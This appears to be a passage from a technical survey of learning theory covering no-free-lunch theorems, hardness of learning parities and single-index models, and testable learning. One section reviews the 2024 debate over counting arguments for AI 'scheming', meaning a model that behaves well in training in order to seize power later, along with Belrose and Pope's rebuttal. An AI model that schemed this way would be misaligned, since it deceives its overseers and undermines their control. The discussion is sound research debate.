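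Wolpert's main illustration is cross-validation, in which a scientist hides part of the data, tests several algorithms on the hidden part, and keeps the one that predicts it best. A second scientist does the same but keeps the worst one. Each procedure is a fixed rule for turning data into predictions, so each counts as a learner, and under the uniform average they do equally well. Wolpert grants that hardly any scientist would choose the second procedure. He infers that scientists share an implicit prior under which cross-validation works, and that this prior is very hard to write down.

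### Rejecting the prior, or replacing it

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the fourth premise repeats the assumption it is meant to support. Averaging evenly over priors means choosing a uniform prior over priors, which gives back the uniform P_F. Under that P_F, each unseen label remains a fair coin flip however much data the learner has, so the theorem shows only that all learners perform equally when nothing can be learned.

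Earlier critics had made this point and added that the real world is more regular than that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think they conceded too much, because critics who propose a different P_F then have to justify it. They ask instead why anyone should accept a probability distribution over learning problems at all. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, the uniform choice needs an argument, and philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that ignorance alone justifies it. If they are physical chances, some process must generate learning problems with those chances, and Wolpert only hints at what it might be. The PAC definition doesn't require a probability distribution over learning problems.

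A weaker result holds without P_F. If a learner's error on unseen inputs averages 1/2 across functions, its error on some function must be at least 1/2, while a learner that always outputs that function makes no errors on it. Sterkenburg's model-relative guarantees rest on this result, which does not imply that all learners are equally good.

Wolpert also replies to the PAC guarantees. They fix the target and average over samples that might have been drawn, but someone using a learner has one particular sample and does not know the target. Turning a PAC guarantee into a statement about the unknown target given that sample requires a P_F. The disagreement is thus about the first premise, that a justification must be conditional on the data in hand. As Wolpert acknowledges, Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians have long disagreed about this, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not help decide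 between them.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, accept a prior over targets but replace the uniform one with a version of the Solomonoff prior, which favours simplicity. A function's weight is the probability, after some normalisation, that a universal computer (one that can run any program) prints the function's list of labels when fed random bits. A program of k bits contributes 2^(−k) to this weight, as with the description-length weights.

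Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this prior some learner has an average error below 1/2. The proof considers a learner that has seen all but a fixed number of the 2^n inputs. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. The function "always 1" has a short program, so its weight stays above some constant however large n is, while the weights of the other functions that fit those labels shrink towards zero. On any other sample, the learner predicts all 0s or all 1s for the rest, whichever has the lower average error, and that error is at most 1/2. The advantage comes from a single function, and the learner needs almost all the labels to get it. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

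Lattimore and Hutter expect more from a learner that outputs the simplest function consistent with its data, provided that the training inputs are well chosen. In their example, the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings and the label is the first bit. If the learner trains on the eight strings that begin with 0, it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and be wrong on the other eight. If coin flips decide which strings it trains on, it will very likely find the rule. (With so few inputs, which function counts as simplest can depend on the choice of computer, so they recommend imagining a larger version.) The choice of training inputs therefore matters a great deal to the error on unseen inputs when P_F favours simple functions, although it made no difference under a uniform P_F.

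Wolpert replies that this work assumes a particular prior and then finds differences between learners under it, which is consistent with his theorems. His reply seems correct, because the Solomonoff prior, though more plausible than the uniform one, is still an assumption in this theorem about how targets arise.

### Counting functions, programs and parameters

In 2024 there was a dispute over whether a uniform prior over functions describes which functions neural networks tend to learn. It began with an argument about AI systems that Carlsmith discusses in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A "schemer" is a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that many goals would give a system a reason to do this, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well without such a plan, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a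 schemer. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training examples, and almost all of them are wrong on nearly every unseen pair. If these functions were equally likely, a network that fits its training data would practically never learn to add, but networks do generalise on this task. The argument has the same structure as the three-bit proof. Under a uniform P_F, every learner would have an average error of 19,998/19,999 on the unseen pairs.

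Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training avoids such networks, although they exist close to the ones it finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that having no reason to favour any outcome does not justify treating all outcomes as equally likely. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

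Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a counting argument of his own, agreed that counting functions does not work but argued for counting programs or parameter settings instead. Suppose that each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A function with a 20-bit program then gets at least 2^(−20) of the weight, because any bits after those 20 have no effect. A function whose shortest program is a 1,000-bit lookup table gets only about 2^(−1000). This is essentially Lattimore and Hutter's prior, which is uniform over bits but extremely uneven over functions. It favours generalising over memorising, so the addition example does not refute it, and Hubinger thinks that such a count can still support concern about schemers. Belrose objected that programs for a universal computer are a poor model of neural networks.

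Counting parameter settings is closer to what happens in practice. It weights each function by the share of randomly initialised networks that compute it, as in Mingard and colleagues' measurements on seven-bit inputs. Hubinger was happy to use this measure in principle but doubted that anyone understands it well enough. Belrose also preferred it to a uniform measure, but would not call it a counting argument because it relies on the actual distribution of initial parameters, not on indifference between possibilities.

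| What is counted | Weight of a function | Does it describe a trained network's preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | The same for all | No: it predicts that networks never generalise |
| Programs | Higher for functions with short programs | Only by analogy, since a network is not a universal computer running random programs |
| Parameter settings | The share of random networks that compute the function | In part: it leaves out what training adds, and measurements cover only small networks |

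Belrose and Pope report that Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. The argument still depends on some rough measure over the "ways", though not on all functions being equally likely, and Belrose and Pope object that no one has specified that measure.

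Belrose and Pope's addition example shows that networks do not weight all functions equally, but it does not show whether their inductive biases make schemers more or less likely. A schemer and a system with the intended goal could behave identically on every input that the training distribution produces. No number of examples from that distribution would then tell them apart, and which one training finds would depend on the learner's inductive biases. The low probability they give to scheming therefore needs separate evidence about those biases, and they sketch some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues.

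## Hardness results that hold only for some input distributions

Unlike uniformly random functions, parities can be learned, because a short calculation recovers the target from its labels. But Abbe and Sandon showed that noisy gradient descent fails to learn them when the inputs are uniform. This failure depends on a particular combination of inputs, targets and learner, and changing one of the three often removes it. Below, d is the number of bits or coordinates in an input.

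### What averages reveal about a parity

A k-parity is the product of k of the d input bits. With d = 100 and k = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ candidates. Few examples are needed to determine the right one, but finding it takes a lot of computation. Under uniform inputs, a wrong candidate matches each label with probability 1/2, so the chance that any wrong candidate fits 80 examples is below 1 in 2,000. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, put the number of examples needed at the order of k log d.

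A statistical query learner receives averages over examples instead of the individual examples. It submits a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of that function to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on large batches is similar, because each step moves the parameters by an average over examples. If the network computes h(x) and the loss is (h(x) − y)², the target affects the gradient only through the average of y times the derivative of h with respect to the parameters.

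Since labels are +1 or −1, any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form y·g(x). The first part has the same average for every target. If the target is χ_S, the second part averages E[χ_S(x)g(x)], which under uniform inputs is the Fourier coefficient ĝ(S). By Parseval's identity, the squares of these coefficients sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them can exceed τ in size. For every other target, 0 is an acceptable answer for the second part.

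With τ = 0.01, roughly the accuracy of an average over 10,000 examples, an answer of 0 rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so ruling out 5 × 10²⁰ takes more than 5 × 10¹⁶ queries. For fixed k, the number of k-parities grows like d^k, so a learner needs d^Ω(k) queries, where the exponent is at least proportional to k. Cornacchia and Mossel credit Abbe and Sandon with a bound of this form for gradient descent with limited precision, whatever the architecture and starting weights.

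A guess that contains 19 of the 20 relevant bits has zero correlation with the label, as does a guess that contains none. An algorithm that improves by small steps therefore gets no signal of whether it is getting closer. Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, can learn k-parities on a small network if the batches have about d^k examples. This is consistent with the lower bound.

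### Gaussian elimination on the same data

An algorithm that uses the examples one by one has no such difficulty. Write the bits and labels as 0 and 1 again, so that a parity is a sum modulo 2, and let s_i be 1 if bit i belongs to the parity. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns s_i. Take three bits and these examples:

- Input 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- Input 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1.
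- Input 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of the first and third bits. For 100 uniform bits, 110 examples determine the target with probability above 99.9 per cent. Solving the equations takes on the order of d³ steps, whatever k is.

Gaussian elimination works under any input distribution. Given a noiseless sample, it finds a parity that fits, and because the class of all parities on d bits has VC dimension d, the distribution-free guarantee applies. Elimination therefore learns this class efficiently under every distribution, even though the class is very hard for another learner under the uniform distribution.

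Elimination depends on correct labels. If the third label above were 1 instead of 0, the solution would be the second bit alone, which shares no bit with the true target. Theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm succeeds when even a small fraction of the labels are wrong.

### Biased bits

Now keep the target, and keep a learner that uses only averages, but change the inputs. The bits stay independent, and each has mean μ instead of 0. The label is the product of k bits, so its mean is μ^k. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, with mean μ^(k−1). The covariance of the label with a relevant bit is therefore

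μ^(k−1) − μ · μ^k = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1).

An irrelevant bit is independent of the label, so their covariance is 0. For k = 3 and μ = 0.5, a relevant bit's covariance with the label is 0.1875. With 2,000 examples, each estimated covariance is typically off by about 0.02, so the learner can pick the three relevant bits out of a hundred. This takes one average per bit, whereas uniform inputs required a search through 161,700 triples.

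The best bias depends on k, because a product of many moderately biased bits is again close to a fair coin.

| k | Mean of each bit, μ | Covariance of the label with a relevant bit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0000014 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.037 |

Biased inputs also make partly correct guesses correlate with the label. A guess of k bits that contains r of the relevant ones has covariance μ^(2k−2r) − μ^(2k) with the label. (The formula in Cornacchia and Mossel has r in place of 2r, apparently a misprint.) For k = 3 and μ = 0.5, the covariance is 0 with no correct bits, 0.05 with one, 0.23 with two and 0.98 with all three.

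If a learner is built on the assumption that the target is a parity, it only needs to find which bits matter. An ordinary neural network isn't built on that assumption, and Cornacchia and Mossel find that one trained only on strongly biased inputs fits them well but makes many errors on uniform ones. With d = 100 and μ = 0.95, a biased input has an average of 2.5 bits equal to −1, while a uniform input has an average of 50, so the training and test inputs barely overlap.

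Their remedy is a curriculum, which changes the input distribution during training according to a plan. The network first trains on biased inputs to identify the relevant bits, and then on uniform inputs to learn the parity's values on them. They prove that for even k, a two-layer network trained this way learns any k-parity under uniform inputs with an amount of computation polynomial in d, where the exponent doesn't depend on k. The proof trains the layers one at a time, with starting weights and step sizes chosen to suit the analysis.

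The exponent varies greatly with the loss function. With the hinge loss, a common choice for classification, learning takes about d¹⁹ steps in total. At d = 100 this is 10³⁸, far more than it would take to try all 5 × 10²⁰ parities of twenty bits. With a less common loss based on covariances, learning takes about d³k⁸ steps, or 3 × 10¹⁶ for d = 100 and k = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The experiments went better than these bounds suggest. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units and an ordinary squared loss learned a 20-parity on 100 bits in 16,000 epochs, starting from μ = 0.95, almost exactly the value at which the covariance formula peaks for k = 20. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at 1/2 throughout the first stage and fell quickly once uniform training began. A network trained on uniform inputs from the start had learned nothing after 25,000 epochs.

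The curriculum can fail on other targets. Cornacchia and Mossel define a "Hamming mixture", which equals one parity on inputs with few +1 bits and an unrelated parity on the rest. Biased inputs almost all fall on one side of the cut-off, so a learner can learn the first parity from them but not the second. For any curriculum with a fixed number of stages that ends with uniform inputs, there is a mixture that noisy gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. The curriculum succeeds on ordinary parities because the label depends on the same bits for every input.

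### The information exponent

Single-index models, in which f(x) = q(u·x) for an unknown unit vector u, show the same pattern with standard Gaussian inputs. The information exponent of the link function q is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the k-th Hermite coefficient of q is not zero. With z = u·x, the exponent is 1 for the sign of z, 2 for z², and 3 for the unnormalised third Hermite polynomial, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

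Ben Arous and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the learner knows q and uses each example once, stochastic gradient descent needs about d examples if the exponent s is 1 or 2, and about d^(s−1) if s is larger, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, that is a thousand examples for the sign function, a million for He₃ and a billion for a link with exponent 4.

*On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) attributes the slow learning to the flatness of the loss near the start. In high dimension, a random starting direction has a correlation m of only about 1/√d with u, and for a link with exponent s the average step towards u is proportional to m^(s−1). For d = 10,000 and s = 3, m starts near 0.01, so the average step is about 10,000 times smaller than for a link with exponent 1. Once m reaches 1/2, the remaining time is of order d for any exponent.

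The information exponent therefore describes a learner as well as a target. When y = He₃(u·x), the average of y·x is exactly zero and carries no trace of u. But a learner that first cubes the labels obtains

E[y³x] = E[(z³ − 3z)³ z] · u = 324u,

which points straight at u. Cubed labels vary widely, so the estimate needs many examples, but their number grows only in proportion to d. Neither the inputs nor the target has changed. Recent work captures this with a "generative exponent", the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels. Gradient descent can benefit from it by using examples more than once.

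### Shifting the mean

Suppose now that the learner leaves the labels alone, and that the inputs have mean α instead of 0. The projection becomes z + a, where a = u·α and z is still standard Gaussian. Expanding the cube gives

He₃(z + a) = He₃(z) + 3a He₂(z) + 3a²z + a³, with He₂(z) = z² − 1.

The term 3a²z is a linear signal that was absent before. The average of y(x − α) is now 3a²u, or 0.75u for a = 0.5. At a = 0.1 it is 0.03u, and detecting it takes about 600 times as many examples. If α is perpendicular to u, then a = 0 and the shift does nothing. The learner can't choose α to avoid this because it doesn't know u, but a random α is very unlikely to be almost perpendicular to u on this scale.

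Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, turn this observation into a theorem about a broad class of links. They draw each coordinate of α from a standard Gaussian, so a is standard Gaussian as well. The link must be Lipschitz, which means that its slope is bounded, and must bend noticeably somewhere between −1 and 1. The linear coefficient of the shifted link is then very unlikely to be close to zero, with a bound that depends only on the slope and the amount of bending. (The rate in the paper cannot be right for very small coefficients. For an even link such as |z|, the coefficient changes sign at a = 0, so it is smaller than λ with a probability roughly proportional to λ. The learning results seem to need only the weaker statement.)

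If the link is known, the resulting algorithm recovers u almost exactly from about d ln² d examples, as d grows. It uses shifted inputs until its direction correlates somewhat with u, then unshifted inputs, so it also needs two input distributions. The guaranteed success probability is just under 1/2, because the random starting direction must lie on the same side as u. If the link is unknown, a small neural network finds u from about d² log d examples, and with about d³ it also approximates the target.

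He₃ is not Lipschitz, so the theorem as stated does not cover the example above. Cornacchia and colleagues say they could relax this condition considerably. They also call the perturbation minimal, which is true of its effect on the projection u·x but not of its effect on the whole input. A shift of about one standard deviation in every coordinate moves the mean of the inputs by about √d, which anyone who looked at the data would notice.

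When the inputs are bits, the shift gives each bit its own random bias between −η and η. A two-layer network then learns most functions of k bits, for a fixed k, from about d² examples. In one experiment, the target was x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆. Under uniform inputs (η = 0), training stalled after the network had learned the first term. The plateaus shrank as η rose to 0.5.

But for any biases fixed in advance, some targets are still hard. If the bits have means μ_i, the product of (x_i − μ_i) over k bits has zero covariance with each individual bit, just as an ordinary parity does under uniform inputs. In the Gaussian case, the third Hermite polynomial He₃(z − a) is hard when the projection z has mean a. Shifting the input distribution replaces one set of hard targets with another, and a target chosen without knowledge of the shift is unlikely to be in the new set.

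### Inputs that are not standard Gaussian

The information exponent would be of little use if the theory collapsed under any departure from the Gaussian. It survives some departures better than others. Bruna and colleagues study learners that know the link and consider three kinds of input:

- If the distribution has the Gaussian's rotational symmetry, the sample costs stay essentially the same. The start must be somewhat better than typical, which happens with a probability that depends on the exponent and not on d.
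- If every two-dimensional projection is within a distance of order 1/√d of a Gaussian, gradient descent still succeeds for exponents 1 and 2. The proof adds a polynomial cost in d, which may or may not be real.
- If the coordinates are independent but far from Gaussian, the argument for exponent 2 rests on a conjecture, that training rarely visits directions dominated by a few coordinates.

Simulations with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in 50 dimensions show the need for a better start. For one link of degree 4, the loss falls steadily towards u only when the correlation with u is above about 0.31, while a typical start has a correlation of about 0.14. Some runs that started below 0.31 got stuck, which does not happen with Gaussian inputs.

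Learning can take far fewer examples when Gaussian inputs have unequal variances. In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) train a single neuron by stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Q. Their bounds replace d with an effective dimension computed from Q and the direction u. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 coordinates have variance 1, the others have variance 0.001, and u lies among the first 100. The effective dimension is then about 110, so a link with exponent 3 takes on the order of 12,000 examples instead of 100 million. The theorem requires the inputs to vary substantially along u, so it would not apply if u lay among the low-variance coordinates.

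### Why neither nice inputs nor nice targets are enough

The hard cases discussed so far are fragile. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved target is always enough on its own to make gradient-based learning work.

He considers targets that oscillate along a hidden direction, such as cos(2πw·x), under any sufficiently smooth input distribution, including Gaussians and Gaussian mixtures. If w is long and its direction is random, the gradient at any given parameter setting is almost the same for every w, whatever network the learner trains. The variation shrinks exponentially as the input dimension d and the squared length of w grow together. As with parities, this happens because targets with different hidden directions are nearly uncorrelated. Under standard Gaussian inputs, two such cosines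 with perpendicular vectors of length 2 have a correlation below 10⁻⁶⁸.

The difficulty comes from a nearly flat loss, not from bad local minima. If the learner fits another cosine, the loss has minima at w and −w, a maximum at 0, and no other critical points. Everywhere else it slopes towards a minimum, but so slightly that rounding errors or sampling noise hide the slope.

Shamir's theorem is consistent with the result that a random shift makes every link as easy as a linear one, because the shift theorem holds the link fixed while d grows, and its constant depends on the link. For a cosine with |w| = 2, normalised to variance 1, a shift creates a linear signal of at most 10⁻³³. The number of examples needed is still proportional to d, but the constant is around 10⁶⁶. In Shamir's theorem the frequency may grow with d, so no single constant covers all the targets.

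Shamir fixes a single target network in advance, a sum of simple units with linearly independent weights, cut off at 0 and 1. He shows that, on some input distribution, every efficient linearly invariant algorithm fails to learn this network, under the same assumption about random logical formulas that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used for DNF formulas. An algorithm is linearly invariant if its predictions stay the same when an invertible linear map is applied to all the inputs. Gradient descent has this property if the user first rescales the data to have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, which is common practice.

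The proof turns a hard target into a hard input distribution. Suppose the algorithm could learn the fixed network, with weight matrix W*, under every input distribution. For any other network of the same shape, with weights W, some invertible matrix M satisfies W = MᵀW*, so that network gives an input x the same label that the fixed network gives Mx. The algorithm can learn the fixed network from the inputs Mx, so by invariance it can also learn the other network from the inputs x. It could therefore learn every network of this shape under every distribution, which the assumption rules out.

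Some restriction on the algorithm is necessary here, because a learner built for one known target can output it without looking at the data.

### Hardness for every efficient algorithm

Some problems that gradient methods cannot solve are easy for other algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination. Cryptographic hardness results rule out every efficient algorithm, provided their assumptions hold. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) assumes the existence of certain generators that expand a short random seed into a much longer string. Each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits, yet no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the string from true randomness. Under this assumption, the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can learn three-layer networks of ReLU units (which output the larger of 0 and a weighted sum) from standard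 Gaussian inputs, even if the learner may output any rule. The same assumption implies that three-layer Boolean circuits are hard to learn when the input bits are uniform.

The proof has the same form as Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's for DNF formulas, but here an input encodes which seed bits go into one output bit, and the label is that output bit. The encoding uses blocks of n bits, each with a single 0 that marks one seed bit. For n = 100, a block of uniform bits has exactly one 0 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁸, so a learner could ignore correctly encoded inputs. If each bit is 0 with probability 1/n, the probability rises to 37 per cent. The paper's hardness proof for DNF formulas therefore covers biased bits but not uniform ones. Bias makes parities of a few bits easier for gradient methods to learn, but here it makes the hard-to-predict inputs more common.

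A network can convert Gaussian inputs to biased bits by splitting each coordinate's values at a point that only a fraction 1/n of them fall below, and treating the two sides as 0 and 1. This takes an additional layer, so a hardness result for two-layer networks with biased bits gives one for three-layer networks with Gaussian inputs.

In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) consider a three-layer network chosen by an adversary, with a little random noise then added to all its weights. They show that learning this network from Gaussian inputs is still hard under the same assumption, because the noise is too small to disrupt the computation that the network encodes. For two-layer networks, however, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) gave an efficient algorithm that works when the inputs are Gaussian and the weight matrix is not close to degenerate.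 That result needs its assumption about the inputs, because Daniely and colleagues also show that two-layer networks with noisy weights are hard to learn when the inputs are biased bits with Gaussian noise added to each one. This noise is drawn afresh for every input, unlike the single random shift that helps with single-index models.

Real inputs are often said to lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) prove in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* that this alone does not make learning easy, even if the surface bends only gently. For example, a one-dimensional curve can be long enough to pass near all 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube, and learning on it can then be as hard as learning on uniform bits. They also show that learning becomes feasible if the surface's volume is suitably limited, because a moderate number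 of small patches then covers the surface and a learner can predict from the nearest labelled example.

### Changing only the learner

The lower bound for statistical queries applies to a whole class of parities, not to a single known one such as the full parity, which is the product of all d bits. Ordinary networks still have difficulty learning the full parity. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent with added noise fails on any fixed parity above a minimum size. Since there is no set of candidates to search, the difficulty comes from the learner's starting point and update rule.

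The starting weights can determine whether gradient descent succeeds. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe et al., 2025) shows that gradient descent learns the full parity efficiently if each starting weight is +1 or −1, chosen at random, but fails if Gaussian noise of a large enough constant size is added to those weights. The inputs, target and architecture are the same in both cases.

The majority function shows why equal weights help. Its coefficient on the full parity is −1/2 for three bits and still has size 0.08 for 101 bits, because it shrinks only like 1/√d. Changing the signs of some weights can change the sign of this coefficient but not its size. A unit that weighs all bits equally therefore has a detectable correlation with the full parity before training starts. If one weight is larger than all the others combined, the unit copies one bit, and the correlation is exactly 0.

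Equal weights do not help with parities of about half the bits. By symmetry, the majority of 101 bits has the same coefficient on every set of 51 bits, and there are about 2 × 10²⁹ such sets. The squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so none of these can exceed about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Starting weights of ±1 are therefore a form of prior knowledge that favours the full parity, even if nobody intended it.

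For each hard case, the table lists one change to each object that makes learning easy. Only the cryptographic result rules out a better learner, and only if its assumption is true.

| Hard case | Change the inputs | Change the target | Change the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-parity, uniform bits, gradient descent | Bias the bits, to find which ones matter | A single bit | Gaussian elimination, if labels are correct |
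| Link He₃, standard Gaussian inputs, each example used once | Shift the mean | Add a linear term | Cube the labels |
| Rapidly oscillating cosine, Gaussian inputs, gradient methods | Shrink the inputs, which slows the oscillation | A lower frequency | The theorem covers only gradient methods |
| Three-layer network, Gaussian inputs, any efficient algorithm | Few enough distinct inputs to memorise | Two layers with non-degenerate weights | None, if the generators exist |
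| Full parity, uniform bits, noisy starting weights | Let only a few bits vary | A single bit | Start from weights of exactly ±1 |

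## Checking or relaxing the assumption

Some guarantees fall between those that hold for every D and those that hold for a single D. In *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, Bartlett and Williamson (1991) argued that PAC learning is too stringent in requiring success under every D, and unrealistic in assuming that training inputs and later inputs follow the same D. They instead required success only under distributions that meet a "reasonableness" condition with an adjustable parameter, which let them extend results for uniform inputs to non-uniform ones. For example, they bounded the time that the perceptron algorithm takes to learn a halfspace. They also bounded the number of examples needed when training and test distributions differ.

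A simple condition of this kind is that D never gives a region more than c times its uniform probability. The perceptron illustrates how c affects running time. This algorithm keeps a weight vector and, after each mistake, adds the example to it if the example is positive and subtracts it if negative. For inputs of length 1, it makes at most about 1/γ² corrections, where γ is the distance from the true boundary to the nearest example. If a distribution puts inputs extremely close to the boundary, the number of corrections can be arbitrarily large.

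*The Perceptron Algorithm Is Fast for Non-Malicious Distributions* (Baum) showed that inputs near the boundary do little harm if D is uniform on the unit sphere in n dimensions. A band of width ε/(2√n) around the boundary has probability below ε/2, so the learner can misclassify every input in it and still meet its target. The inputs outside the band are far enough from the boundary that about n/ε² corrections suffice. If D can give a region up to c times its uniform probability, the same argument needs a band c times narrower and about c² times as many corrections.

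The same condition limits the error when the distribution changes between training and use. If the test distribution gives no region more than c times its training probability, an error of ε under the training distribution becomes at most cε under the test distribution. In the earlier threshold example, no value of c is large enough, because there are no training inputs between 0.4 and 0.8.

Baum proposed another relaxation, in which two adversaries who cannot communicate choose the target and D separately. He takes this to mean that, relative to D, the target's boundary is equally likely to face in any direction. Averaged over directions, a band with uniform probability εδ/2 also has probability εδ/2 under D, so its probability under D exceeds ε/2 for at most a fraction δ of directions. The perceptron then succeeds in about n²/(ε³δ²) steps under any D. This model assumes nothing about D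 alone, but it assumes that the boundary has no special tendency to run through dense regions. That assumption would fail if loan applicants adjusted their figures to clear a known cut-off, because many would then lie close to the boundary.

### Why nobody can test for a Gaussian

An analyst cannot confirm from a sample that D meets a condition like the one with c. Suppose someone draws a million points from a Gaussian and defines D as the uniform distribution over those points. D is as far from Gaussian as possible, since a Gaussian gives these million points a total probability of zero. But 100 inputs from D contain no repeat 99.5 per cent of the time, and then look exactly like a Gaussian sample. The same argument applies to larger samples if D is built from more points, so no finite sample can establish that inputs are Gaussian. A similar argument for n-bit strings, with D uniform over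 a random half of them, shows that testing for uniformity takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

For learning halfspaces in ten dimensions, however, the million points are a good substitute for a Gaussian, because every halfspace contains nearly the same fraction of the points as of the Gaussian's probability mass. A test that accepted this D would therefore do no harm.

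### Testable learning

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan built a model of learning on this observation. A testable learner receives labelled examples and either outputs a hypothesis or rejects the data. It must satisfy two conditions:

- Whatever D is, and however noisy the labels are, it rarely outputs a hypothesis with an error above opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error in the class.
- If D is the assumed distribution, it rarely rejects.

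An algorithm that rejects everything meets the first condition, and one that never rejects can meet the second, so only the combination is useful. The first condition limits how often the algorithm outputs a bad hypothesis across all runs, but not how often its hypothesis is bad when it accepts. For example, if it rejects 99 times in 100 under some D, the one hypothesis it outputs may be bad.

When labels are noisy, measuring the hypothesis's error on fresh labelled examples cannot replace the test. Suppose the learner aims to come within 0.01 of opt and its hypothesis errs on 25 per cent of fresh inputs. D may have violated the assumption and the learner missed a nearly perfect halfspace, or D may be Gaussian and every halfspace errs on at least 24 per cent. The algorithm should reject in the first case and accept in the second, but the error rate is the same in both.

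Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm for halfspaces under Gaussian inputs works as follows:

1. It rejects if any coordinate is too often very large, and discards the few examples in which one is.
2. It estimates the average of every product of coordinates up to a certain degree, and rejects if any average differs noticeably from its Gaussian value. These values are 0 for x₁x₂, 1 for x₁² and 3 for x₁⁴.
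3. It fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels and thresholds it, as the original halfspace algorithm does.

The averages in step 2 are called moments. If they are close to those of a Gaussian, then few inputs lie far from the origin along any direction, and no thin slab contains much more of the inputs than it would under a Gaussian. A low-degree polynomial fits a halfspace badly only far from the origin and in a thin slab around the halfspace's boundary, so the earlier approximation proof still works, and step 3 can find a good polynomial.

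The moment test detects the departures in the earlier examples. For example, a duplicated coordinate gives x₁x₂ an average of 1 instead of 0, and a coordinate that is uniform between −√3 and √3 has a fourth moment that is too small. For uniform bits, the test instead checks that the bits in every group up to a certain size are close to uniform and independent.

This first algorithm takes time n^Õ(1/ε⁴). For ε = 0.1 it compares moments up to degree about 280,000, so nobody could run it. Later work reduced the time to n^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for learners that use the assumption without testing it. *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) extended the method to classes with curved polynomial boundaries. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs with a weaker error guarantee of O(opt) + ε. The algorithm also reaches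 opt + ε in polynomial time if the noise flips each label with a probability below some limit under 1/2. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) treats this noise condition as another assumption to test.

For other classes the test costs far more than the learning. The table compares running times for learning with adversarial label noise.

| Class and assumed inputs | Trusting the assumption | Testing it |
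|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, Gaussian, error opt + ε | n^Õ(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Halfspaces, Gaussian, error O(opt) + ε | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision trees of size s, uniform bits | n^O(log(s/ε)) | n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex sets, Gaussian | n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) | 2^Ω(n) |
| Monotone functions, uniform bits | 2^Õ(√n/ε²) | 2^Ω(n) |

The proof for convex sets again uses a finite set of Gaussian points, exponentially many in a high dimension. After removing a small fraction of them, none of the remaining points lies inside the convex hull of the others, so for any subset, some convex set contains exactly those points, as with points on a circle. If a coin flip decides whether each point is in the subset, a learner can only guess the labels of points it has not seen. But the inputs look Gaussian, so the algorithm has to accept them. Halfspaces avoid this problem because they cannot pick out arbitrary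 subsets of so many points. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan found the result surprising because low-degree polynomials approximate convex sets under Gaussian inputs too.

### Bounded distinguishers and testers that abstain

In July 2026, the idea of testing only what matters received a general form. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, fix a class F of functions with values 0 and 1 and define the fooling distance between distributions P and Q as

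dist_F(P, Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f in F.

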